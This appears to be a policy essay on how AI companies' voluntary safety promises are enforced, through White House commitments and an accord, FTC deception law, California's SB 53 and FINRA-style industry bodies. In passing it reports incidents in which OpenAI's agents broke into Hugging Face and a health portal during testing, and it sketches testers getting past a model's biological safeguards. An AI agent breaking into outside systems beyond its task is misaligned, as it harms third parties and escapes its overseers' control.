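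### Why breaking a promise can pay

Suppose two AI companies have each promised to test their models carefully. The table shows what each would earn, with company A's earnings first. The numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts corners** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If company B is careful, company A earns 3 by being careful too and 4 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A earns 1 by being careful and 2 by cutting corners. Either way, A gains 1 by breaking its promise, and B faces the same choice. Both therefore cut corners and earn 2, although each would have earned 3 if both had kept their promises.

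A penalty can change this. If a company that cuts corners has to pay a penalty S with probability p, cutting corners costs it p × S on average. Since it gains only 1 by cutting corners, being careful becomes the better choice once p × S is greater than 1. The penalty this takes depends on the chance of detection:

- With a one-in-four chance, S must exceed 4, which is the most a company can earn in this example.
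- With a one-in-two chance, S must exceed 2.
- With a nine-in-ten chance, S only has to exceed about 1.1.

Better monitoring can therefore replace some of the penalty, but no amount of monitoring works if S is zero.

The penalty also has to apply to both companies. If B stays outside the scheme, it can cut corners without penalty and earn 4, while A stays careful and earns 1. A would do better to leave too and earn 2. If B is inside and careful, A can still gain by leaving, since it would earn 4 instead of 3. So when companies can leave freely, even a severe penalty won't keep them in the scheme.

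Real companies compete year after year, which makes promises easier to sustain. Suppose each company stays careful until it sees the other cheat, and then cuts corners for good. A company that cheats would earn 4 in the first year and 2 in each year after that, instead of 3 every year. Keeping the promise pays as long as a company values next year's earnings more than half as much as this year's. But each company has to be able to see what the other is doing, and a company that expects the next model to determine permanently who leads the industry may not care much about later years.

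### The promises of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One is whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and another is whether it reports its safety evaluations. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

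The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and use. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Just one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the companies also build few models, so the commitment on weights fit them poorly. The 17% may therefore understate the companies' security.

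The scores can also make a company look better than it is, because it earns the point for having a document that describes a safety programme, whether or not the programme works well. OpenAI had the highest score, but by the summer of 2026 it was running tests of its most capable agents without monitoring for misaligned behaviour.

Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. The wording was often vague, and the White House set up no way to monitor whether companies kept their promises. It's also hard to tell whether the promises changed anything, since many of the companies might have done the same work anyway. The researchers suggest that future commitments should specify what evidence would be enough to show compliance, and that companies could publish a progress report after six months.

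The promises also depended on political interest. In November 2024, after Donald Trump won the presidential election, a reporter asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their promises. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, Inflection AI and Scale AI said they would, and Nvidia said its position hadn't changed. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI said it was committed to working with the new administration. None of the companies announced that it was withdrawing, but most didn't reaffirm their promises.

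### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a more demanding promise. Under the safety framework it first published in 2023, it would pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The promise applied regardless of what other companies did so, in terms of the example above, Anthropic was promising to be careful even if it earned 1 while a rival earned 4.

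Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026, in the third version of its framework. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. The new version relies more on openness, including regular public risk reports like the one METR reviewed. It also allows for a delay if Anthropic believes it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

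Anthropic's argument is reasonable, and the payoff table supports it, since a company that is careful alone does badly and doesn't stop its rival. But this was already true in 2023. A promise to pause regardless of competitors is most valuable when competitors are racing, which is when Anthropic gave it up. In its defence, Anthropic changed the policy openly and explained why, which is much better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it.

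The change eventually hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. They objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the abandoned promise to pause. Over 1,000 people signed within a week.

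This came at an awkward time for a company preparing to sell shares to the public, but it came nine months after the change, and Anthropic hasn't restored the promise. Critics also can't accuse a company of abandoning a promise it never made, so relying on reputation may encourage companies to promise less.

### The White House Accord

The Accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It describes four layers of control that a company developing frontier models should have:

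1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
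4. An independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. The National Law Review points out that it contains no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it, and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that it lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

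AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, an opinion newsletter, argues that the signatories already had all four layers, so the promise required nothing new of them. That seems too harsh. They did have safety teams and outside evaluators, but testing a model isn't the same as checking the controls around it. Taking the third layer seriously would probably require most of the companies to let outsiders see much more than they do now.

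Some rivals have already stayed outside the scheme. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. No Chinese developer signed either.

### Dates for the promises

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The signatories agreed on some on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House's list has SpaceX in place of xAI; Elon Musk runs both.

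| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet and check whether the company has complied |

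The dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they are less useful for judging whether it has done the work well. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that there is no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline before an auditor had checked anything. In the White House statement, as CNA (2026) quotes it, the companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can presumably write its own.

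By 6 December none of the deadlines had arrived, but OpenAI had arguably met one early. On 16 November it announced agreements with four outside groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the work supports its commitments under the Accord. METR's part is closest to what the Accord describes, since it will examine both alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire's work is useful but isn't auditing, since it will mainly help OpenAI's own researchers.

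Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements and thinks they may well satisfy the Accord, but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September.

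OpenAI made two promises about outside evaluators within three weeks, but in November it mentioned only the weaker one. A vague joint promise can do some harm by giving a company an easier standard to be measured against.

Anthropic's October arrangement with METR, which gives METR's staff much deeper access, could also count towards the December deadline. The other four signatories don't appear to have named an auditor yet.

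### Customers, investors and boards

Customers could leave a company that breaks its promises, but they rarely see what happens inside a laboratory, and the damage often falls on someone else. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health portal, the people using ChatGPT got the same service as before. Large buyers, such as governments and banks, have more influence because they can write safety conditions into a contract and ask for evidence.

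Investors have more reason to care about rare disasters, since a lawsuit or a forced shutdown could wipe out much of what they own. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Going public also makes misleading statements riskier, because shareholders can sue if a company deceives them about something that affects the share price. But the same investors may also be impatient for the next release.

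The Accord's board committee may matter more than it seems to. The agreement doesn't say what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem, but company law partly fills the gap. In 2019 the Supreme Court of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. Listeria in its products had killed three people, and the shareholder alleged that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Directors who have received an auditor's written warning would also find it hard to claim that they didn't know about the problem. Lawsuits like this are hard to win, however, and they compensate the company and its shareholders rather than the public.

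### The case for using deception law

The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. Londono (2026) argues in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that this power can give voluntary promises legal force. If a company publicly commits to a safety practice and then does something else, the FTC can punish it.

A claim, omission or practice is legally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to them. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) says the FTC does not consider AI products exempt. The FTC has already applied this test to AI. Covington's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* (2026) cites a January 2025 order against DoNotPay over its claims about what its "robot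 lawyer" could do.

Online privacy is the main precedent. American companies published privacy policies, often though no law required it, and the FTC then brought hundreds of cases against companies that didn't follow their own policies. *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren't just voluntary* predicted that the agency would find ways to treat the 2023 White House commitments similarly, but stressed that this would be no substitute for legislation.

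This route is attractive because officials don't have to write technical rules that soon go out of date. Companies choose promises that suit their technology, and the government only has to check whether they kept them. It can also lead to a large penalty. In 2011, Facebook, now Meta, settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises by accepting an order about its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

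The Facebook case also shows how slow the process can be. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It has to obtain an order and then catch the company breaking it, and with Facebook that took eight years from the settlement. A fine that far away may hardly deter a company trying to release the next frontier model within months.

Vague wording also makes promises hard to enforce. The Accord mostly describes what companies "should" do, so a company that hires a friendly auditor and ignores the report may not have said anything false. The FTC would have a much better case against a specific claim, such as a statement that staff monitor every training run. It would also have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, which is less obvious for a test inside a laboratory than for the privacy of their photographs.

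The agency's willingness to act is also uncertain. In April 2026 only two of its five commissioners' seats were filled, after President Trump dismissed both Democrats. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators that the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). He has since opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The threat of enforcement is therefore real, but it depends heavily on who runs the agency.

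A more basic objection is that deception law applies only to companies that make claims, so a company can avoid liability for breaking safety promises by making none. If the FTC enforced these promises strictly, a sensible company lawyer would recommend making fewer of them and stating more goals instead of commitments. Deception law is therefore good at keeping companies honest about their safety work, but it gives them little reason to do more of it.

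FTC Commissioner Mark Meador has described how self-regulation and enforcement can support each other. AdExchanger's *Hot Takes From FTC Commissioner Mark Meador On Cookies* reports that he praised the National Advertising Division, an industry-backed body that reviews advertisements and refers companies to the FTC if they refuse to correct misleading claims. An AI equivalent could do much of the checking itself, which would make broken promises more likely to be detected. Meador also warned that established companies can use such bodies to keep out new competitors.

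### Lawsuits and California's law

A company can be sued over actual harm even if it never promised anything. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Duball describes a separate class action whose plaintiffs allege that the same break-in violated California's computer crime law. They argue that OpenAI can't avoid responsibility by saying its agents acted by themselves.

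If cases like these succeed, they could make carelessness expensive for every developer. But courts usually act only after someone has been hurt, and cases can take years. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the damages it could pay for the very worst accidents would be less than the harm.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and to follow it. It also forbids false or misleading statements about those risks or how the company manages them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The law also protects some whistleblowers.

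This fixes two of the problems with deception law. A large developer can't avoid the duty by staying silent or declining to sign an accord, and the state can seek a penalty for the first violation.

The size of the penalty is a problem, though. Suppose that cutting a round of tests lets a company release a model early and earn an extra $100 million, and that there is a one-in-four chance of a penalty. By the same calculation as before:

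- Penalty needed to make cutting corners unprofitable: $100 million ÷ ¼ = $400 million
- Maximum penalty for one violation: $1 million

The state would need to prove about 400 violations to make up the difference. Bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits would give the law some force, but the fine alone is unlikely to change a decision about an important release.

Companies also decide most of what they have to follow. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as how the company assesses catastrophic risk and secures its model weights, but lets each company choose its own thresholds and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for the law, in addition to their existing voluntary policies. This lets them keep their more ambitious promises in a document that the statute may not cover.

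A developer can change even the framework it writes to comply with SB 53. If the change is material, the developer has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. If that promise had been in its statutory framework, Anthropic would have had to keep it until it changed the document, and to explain the change, but the law would not have prevented the change. A larger fine wouldn't alter this, because the company would still write the rules it has to follow.

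## How an industry body would write and enforce rules

AI companies in an industry body would write their safety rules together, so no company could relax a rule on its own. Most proposals for such a body copy FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation (SRO) for American securities brokers, which has strong legal powers and a mixed record of using them.

### How FINRA works

A brokerage firm in the United States has to join FINRA before it can trade securities, and so do the brokers who work for it. The firm can't look for an easier regulator, because FINRA is the only one that can register it. Stock exchanges are also self-regulatory organizations, but Thomas points out that a company can choose which exchange to list its shares on, and therefore which rules to follow. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as that of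 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises it.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A public governor can't have a significant business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent connection with one. If all 22 governors vote, the industry governors need to persuade only two public governors to win a majority. This makes the board vulnerable to "composition drift", a worry Nguyen and colleagues mention, in which public governors' own conflicts of interest change over time and the board gradually pays less attention to the public.

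FINRA's rules cover matters such as customer protection, record-keeping, fraud and how firms supervise their staff. A major revision needs the SEC's approval after a period of public comment, which often takes a few months. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules, though it rarely does.

FINRA checks that firms comply by monitoring their operations and sending in examiners. If it finds a violation, FINRA can fine the firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or expel it permanently, which ends its business as a broker. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also bring its own case against a firm, even if FINRA takes no action.

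### FINRA's record

Two of the best-known failures began under FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which also ran the Nasdaq stock market. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers could quote prices in eighths of a dollar, but for many popular shares they avoided the odd eighths, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and sold them straight away would lose at least $250 to the gap, when it could have been $125. The dealers kept the difference, and the NASD hadn't stopped them. This was the kind of failure that critics of industry-run bodies would expect. Thomas notes that after it came to light in 1994, the SEC required more diverse boards, with seats for the public, which is partly why FINRA has public governors.

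The other failure involved Bernard Madoff, who confessed in December 2008 to paying old investors with new investors' money on an enormous scale. FINRA and NASD had regulated his brokerage for decades. FINRA is partly excused because the fraud was in an investment advisory business it had no authority to examine. Adding a government supervisor helps only if it notices what the SRO missed, and the SEC missed this fraud too. Its inspector general later found that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since 1992 without uncovering the fraud.

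Thomas thinks AI would be easier to police, since a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers but not among a dozen AI developers. That seems right about obscure firms, but Madoff had been chairman of Nasdaq, and his standing in the industry probably made people less suspicious of him. Every frontier developer is at least as prominent, and its staff are often the leading experts on its models.

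More recent complaints are that FINRA is too lenient. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, considers its fines too low. Bennett said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. For example, a hypothetical firm that saves $50 million a year by neglecting compliance and pays a $10 million fine every second year comes out $45 million ahead per year on average. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect.

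FINRA has also been slow to use a power it asked for, which is to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms in the first year, although SLCG's analysis of public records identified at least 13 candidates. SLCG advises law firms that sue over securities, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, and FINRA may have had information that SLCG lacked. Even so, at least one firm probably should have received the label.

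The SEC has compared SROs with other arrangements and, according to Thomas, has consistently concluded that their expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture. The SEC has a stake in that conclusion, since without FINRA it would have to do much of the work itself. The complaints about fines and labels are mostly about FINRA's willingness to use its powers, and copying its statute for AI wouldn't make an AI body willing to use them.

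### What the AI proposals would copy

Thomas proposed an AI version of FINRA in April 2026 and worked out the details in July. In between, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO). On 14 July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for a standards body. Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another plan, which the White House was reviewing. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes Bessent's version as an independent regulator that would vet models with input from industry and report to the SEC.

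The table compares the three plans whose authors published them. Thomas's column follows his July version.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Developers with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers whose models reach set scores on the body's benchmarks |
| Board | Independent governors outnumber industry's by two or three | Independent and industry members | An independent majority, with industry, government and open-source members |
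| Rule-making | The body drafts, and a government supervisor approves | The body sets safety standards under a federal agency | The body writes test protocols and updates them, perhaps every quarter |
| Testing | The body's staff test models and audit companies | The body reviews companies' procedures and oversees audits | The body tests models with federal agencies and outside auditors |
| Funding | A levy on providers of computing power | Industry | Mostly industry |
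| Foreign models | Must meet the rules, but their developers get no vote | Must meet the rules; countries later accept each other's approvals | Must meet the rules |

Thomas's and Hassabis's schemes differ most in how soon the rules would bind anyone. In Thomas's, Congress would make membership compulsory from the start. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis would have companies first share their models for testing voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States. Waiting makes some sense, because a bad compulsory test could block safe models and let dangerous ones through. But "up to 30 days" sets no minimum, and Hassabis gives no date for making the tests compulsory. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning quoted by Kahn, accepted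 the voluntary start as pragmatic but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system.

Google's proposal is less clear. Its white paper names FINRA and the electricity grid's SRO as models, and both can penalise companies that break their rules. It also names the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join and which can't revoke a medical licence. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the organisation could "verify independent, voluntary audits". If that means a company may decline the audit, companies could avoid the FARO's oversight more easily than they can avoid FINRA's.

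### Who writes the tests, and who pays

Hassabis would define a frontier model by what it can do. This measures danger better than the amount of computation used in training, which Thomas calls imprecise. But a company knows before training how much computation it will use, whereas under Hassabis's definition it would learn whether the rules apply only after building and testing the model. Thomas would start with computation and let the supervisor replace it with a capability test later.

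Hassabis and Thomas both expect companies to help write the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to eventually develop its own "held-out" tests, which companies haven't seen and so can't train their models to pass. Thomas would borrow engineers from member companies to draft technical rules, and permanent staff who report to the board would enforce them.

In April, Thomas proposed giving each company a seat on the board. By July, he preferred to have members elect fewer industry governors, so that no single company could push through rules that suited it. He also proposed that a new independent governor should need approval from a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independent ones. He wants independent governors whom companies respect, but this rule would let industry block the people meant to check it. With five industry governors, any three could reject a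 candidate.

A more original part of Thomas's plan addresses the problem that an SRO has little reason to write more rules once it has written enough to satisfy the law. He would let the supervisor request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. Companies would usually rather draft a rule themselves than have a government agency do it, so the agency might not often have to carry out the threat.

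The levy on computing power is meant to stop members from controlling the body through its budget. Providers would pass the cost on to everyone who rents their machines, and the law would set upper and lower limits on the rate. The levy is better than relying on fees from a few developers, but it wouldn't remove the problem entirely, since Google is both a major provider of computing power and a frontier developer.

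All three published plans would cover foreign models, but Thomas gives the most detail on how. American cloud companies and resellers could not offer a foreign model unless the SRO had certified it. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the files so that anyone can run them, need a different approach because the developer may have no reason to cooperate. The supervisor would keep a register of models it had tested at public expense. A business that used one would have to declare, under penalty, that it hadn't weakened the safeguards.

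Thomas admits that this would work better on businesses than on individuals. A criminal who downloads a model won't sign a declaration. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* finds a similar gap in Hassabis's plan, which does not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

### One model in Thomas's scheme

According to Thomas, the other proposals hardly discuss who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer disputed a result. Imagine a company whose new model is unusually good at biology. Thomas sketched part of this case in April, and his July article supplies most of the remaining steps:

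1. The company submits the model, which scores above the SRO's threshold for biological risk. This triggers a further set of safety tests.
2. The model fails them. Testers get round its safeguards and obtain help that could be useful in making a weapon. The company must fix the safeguards or hold the model back.
3. The company disputes the result, saying the testers got nothing that isn't already in textbooks. The SRO's enforcement staff try to settle the case, perhaps by asking for stronger filters and a retest.
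4. If the talks fail, the SRO holds a formal hearing and rules against the company.
5. The company appeals to the SRO's board, then to the government supervisor, then to a federal court.
6. If the company releases the model anyway, the SRO can suspend it and impose a fine. If the SRO does nothing, the supervisor can act against the company directly and punish the SRO for neglecting its duty.

Thomas doesn't say whether the company could sell the model while its appeal was pending, which matters more than the size of any fine. If the model would earn $10 million a day and the dispute took 180 days, keeping it off the market would cost the company $1.8 billion. Almost any company would rather settle, even if it thought the test was wrong. If the company could sell the model, the public would bear the risk until the appeal was over. Keeping the model off the market seems better if it might help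 someone make a biological weapon, but the appeal would then have to be much quicker.

By the end of a long appeal, a company might no longer want to sell the model in dispute. David Robinson, who recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*, 2026). Most real decisions would therefore be made in settlement talks, where outsiders see least. FINRA publishes its settlements, and an AI body could do the same, with dangerous details removed.

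Some details would have to stay secret from most of the people involved. Unlike the findings of FINRA's examiners, a test showing how a model helps to make a weapon might itself be "a national security asset", as Nguyen and colleagues put it. The board members and judges who heard the appeal might then need security clearances. Nguyen and colleagues propose setting three levels of disclosure before the first such finding: a public rating for each model, confidential findings for the company, and classified details for cleared officials. They warn that officials are otherwise likely to classify more and more.

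In the imagined case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a 30-day review before release would have come too late. Thomas's SRO would handle this better than Hassabis's proposal because it would audit how companies train models and require tests of models that only a company's own staff use. It would still depend on examiners finding the weak monitoring before the agents exploited it.

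*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by thezvi, quotes a more basic complaint from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who was disappointed that Hassabis's proposed body would judge whether models are dangerous "with no plan for what to do once they are". This is a little unfair, since Hassabis would eventually bar models that fail its tests from the American market and suggests that the body could coordinate a slowdown. But Hassabis doesn't say who could order a slowdown, or what would happen to a company that refused.

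### Why the law requires a supervisor

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can hand public power to private bodies, under what is called the private nondelegation doctrine. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry. In 1940 it upheld a new coal law that let producers only propose minimum prices, which a government commission then approved or changed. A private body may therefore help make binding rules as long as a public body has the final say.

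Courts have disagreed about how much control a government agency must have over an SRO. Congress created an SRO for horse racing in 2020, supervised by the FTC. In November 2022 a federal appeals court ruled against this arrangement because the FTC could reject the SRO's rules but couldn't change them. Within about six weeks, Congress gave the FTC the power to change them. In 2024 the same court objected that the SRO still had too much control over enforcement, though other appeals courts accepted the amended law.

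In November 2024, a federal appeals court barred FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. An AI body that tried to shut a company out of the market permanently would probably face the same objection. It might need to limit itself to temporary suspensions and leave permanent expulsions to its supervisor.

Thomas's scheme addresses these cases fairly directly. The SRO's rules would need approval from the supervisor, which could also edit them, would hear appeals, and could take action against companies itself. Thomas would confine edits to the subjects Congress had given the SRO, to stop a political appointee from taking over the drafting. The supervisor would also have to give reasons, which a court could review. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a law paper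 on this question. In the paper, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues that government systems are not suited to detecting the dangers of advanced models or judging whether companies have dealt with them.

If Frazier is right about the government, an agency could approve a biological safety test that it can't judge. A court might accept that approval, which would leave the SRO supervised in law but not in practice.

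Thomas considers several agencies for the role. The SEC knows how to oversee an SRO, but lacks the technical staff and security clearances to assess cyber or biological threats, which counts against Bessent's plan. Thomas would build the supervisor from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, long known as CAISI and now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The centre isn't close to ready. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says it has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and has stopped publishing its research. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs roughly $1 million a year, so the centre's whole budget would pay for about ten.

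The legal case for an SRO also conflicts with the political one. Thomas likes SROs partly because, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will but couldn't dismiss the board of a private non-profit. But courts accept a private rule-maker only because a government agency controls it, and the president now controls the agency. A president who disliked the board's rules could have the agency veto them, or veto the next candidates for the board. Requiring the agency to give reasons and face court review would slow this down but wouldn't prevent it.

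### How federal oversight fell away

In July the plan's political prospects looked promising. Hassabis had briefed the administration before publishing it, and he told Axios that the administration's response was "very positive" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. Kahn reports that Elon Musk and the chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI responded warmly. Even David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred the plan to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

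The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator. The effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which recounts reporting by The Information. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved. Congress, moving slowly ahead of the November elections, offered no quick alternative.

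Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without a supervisor. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that they hoped to launch a standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises.

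The working group still hadn't agreed whether the Authority should test models itself or add to the testing that the Commerce Department's centre already does. It also hadn't settled who could join. It had discussed several well-known people for senior positions, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, but hadn't approached everyone on the list. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, was a possible scientific adviser. She would bring unusual experience of checking frontier developers, but if she kept her job at METR, she would be advising a body that might accredit METR and its competitors.

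The White House Accord, signed five days after The Information's report, gave the companies some political cover. According to Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the signatories agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices". The accord also states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Zuckerberg's and Huang's companies both signed, but a promise to attend meetings binds them much less than compulsory membership of a regulator would.

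The Authority was probably not yet operating in early December. One news aggregator reported that it had formally launched in October, but later reports still called it planned. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines that the Accord's signatories accepted on 3 December, and none requires them to set up a joint body.

### What the Standards Authority would lack

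Stan reports that the companies based the plan on FINRA, but the resemblance is limited because, without a law, the Authority couldn't make a company join or stop it from leaving. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round of assessments, though the Authority might apply its standards to them later if their models became capable enough. It's unclear how it could apply them to a company that refused. As with other voluntary schemes, a careful member would still have to compete with rivals that hadn't joined.

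Members also couldn't be sure the rules would last. The SEC can restore a FINRA rule that members dislike, but the Authority's members could presumably weaken a rule whenever enough of them agreed. A company that lost a dispute would have no agency to appeal to, and if the Authority didn't punish a member that broke the rules, no supervisor would be required to step in. FINRA's statute lets competing firms coordinate without breaking antitrust law, and the Authority would have no such protection.

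The Authority's only obvious sanctions would be bad publicity and the loss of membership or accreditation. FINRA can end a brokerage's business by expelling it, but a frontier developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models. Robinson called this kind of self-policing "no substitute for hard law", and he is clearly right about enforcement.

The Authority could still do useful work. The Accord doesn't define an independent auditor, and a common standard would make it harder for companies to hire a friendly one. But most signatories will probably have chosen their auditors before the Authority can accredit any, because they have promised to engage one by 31 December 2026, which is about the earliest date on which the Authority was due to start. Shared rules on reporting incidents might help sooner, since even a company with no legal duty to report needs to know what its peers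 would consider serious.

The government could strengthen the Authority without waiting for Congress. Thomas suggests that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow SRO standards approved by the Commerce Department's centre. That would give government customers a reason to care about membership and restore some public review of the rules. The requirement would matter less to a company that sells mainly to consumers, and the centre would need far more staff to review the standards properly.

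### Splitting the work three ways

FINRA writes rules, checks whether firms follow them and punishes those that don't. Combining these jobs saves time, since examiners learn where the rules are weak, but it also gives an organisation reasons not to examine its own mistakes closely. If an AI body had written a poor test, its examiners would have to embarrass their colleagues to report the problem.

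Nguyen and colleagues would split the work between separate organisations with separate funding. One would write the specifications for what counts as "safe" and "tested", without money from AI companies. A second would build shared software and equipment for testing, and industry could pay for it. They suggest a body like MLCommons, an engineering consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, for this second role. Shared equipment would let people compare results from different evaluators.

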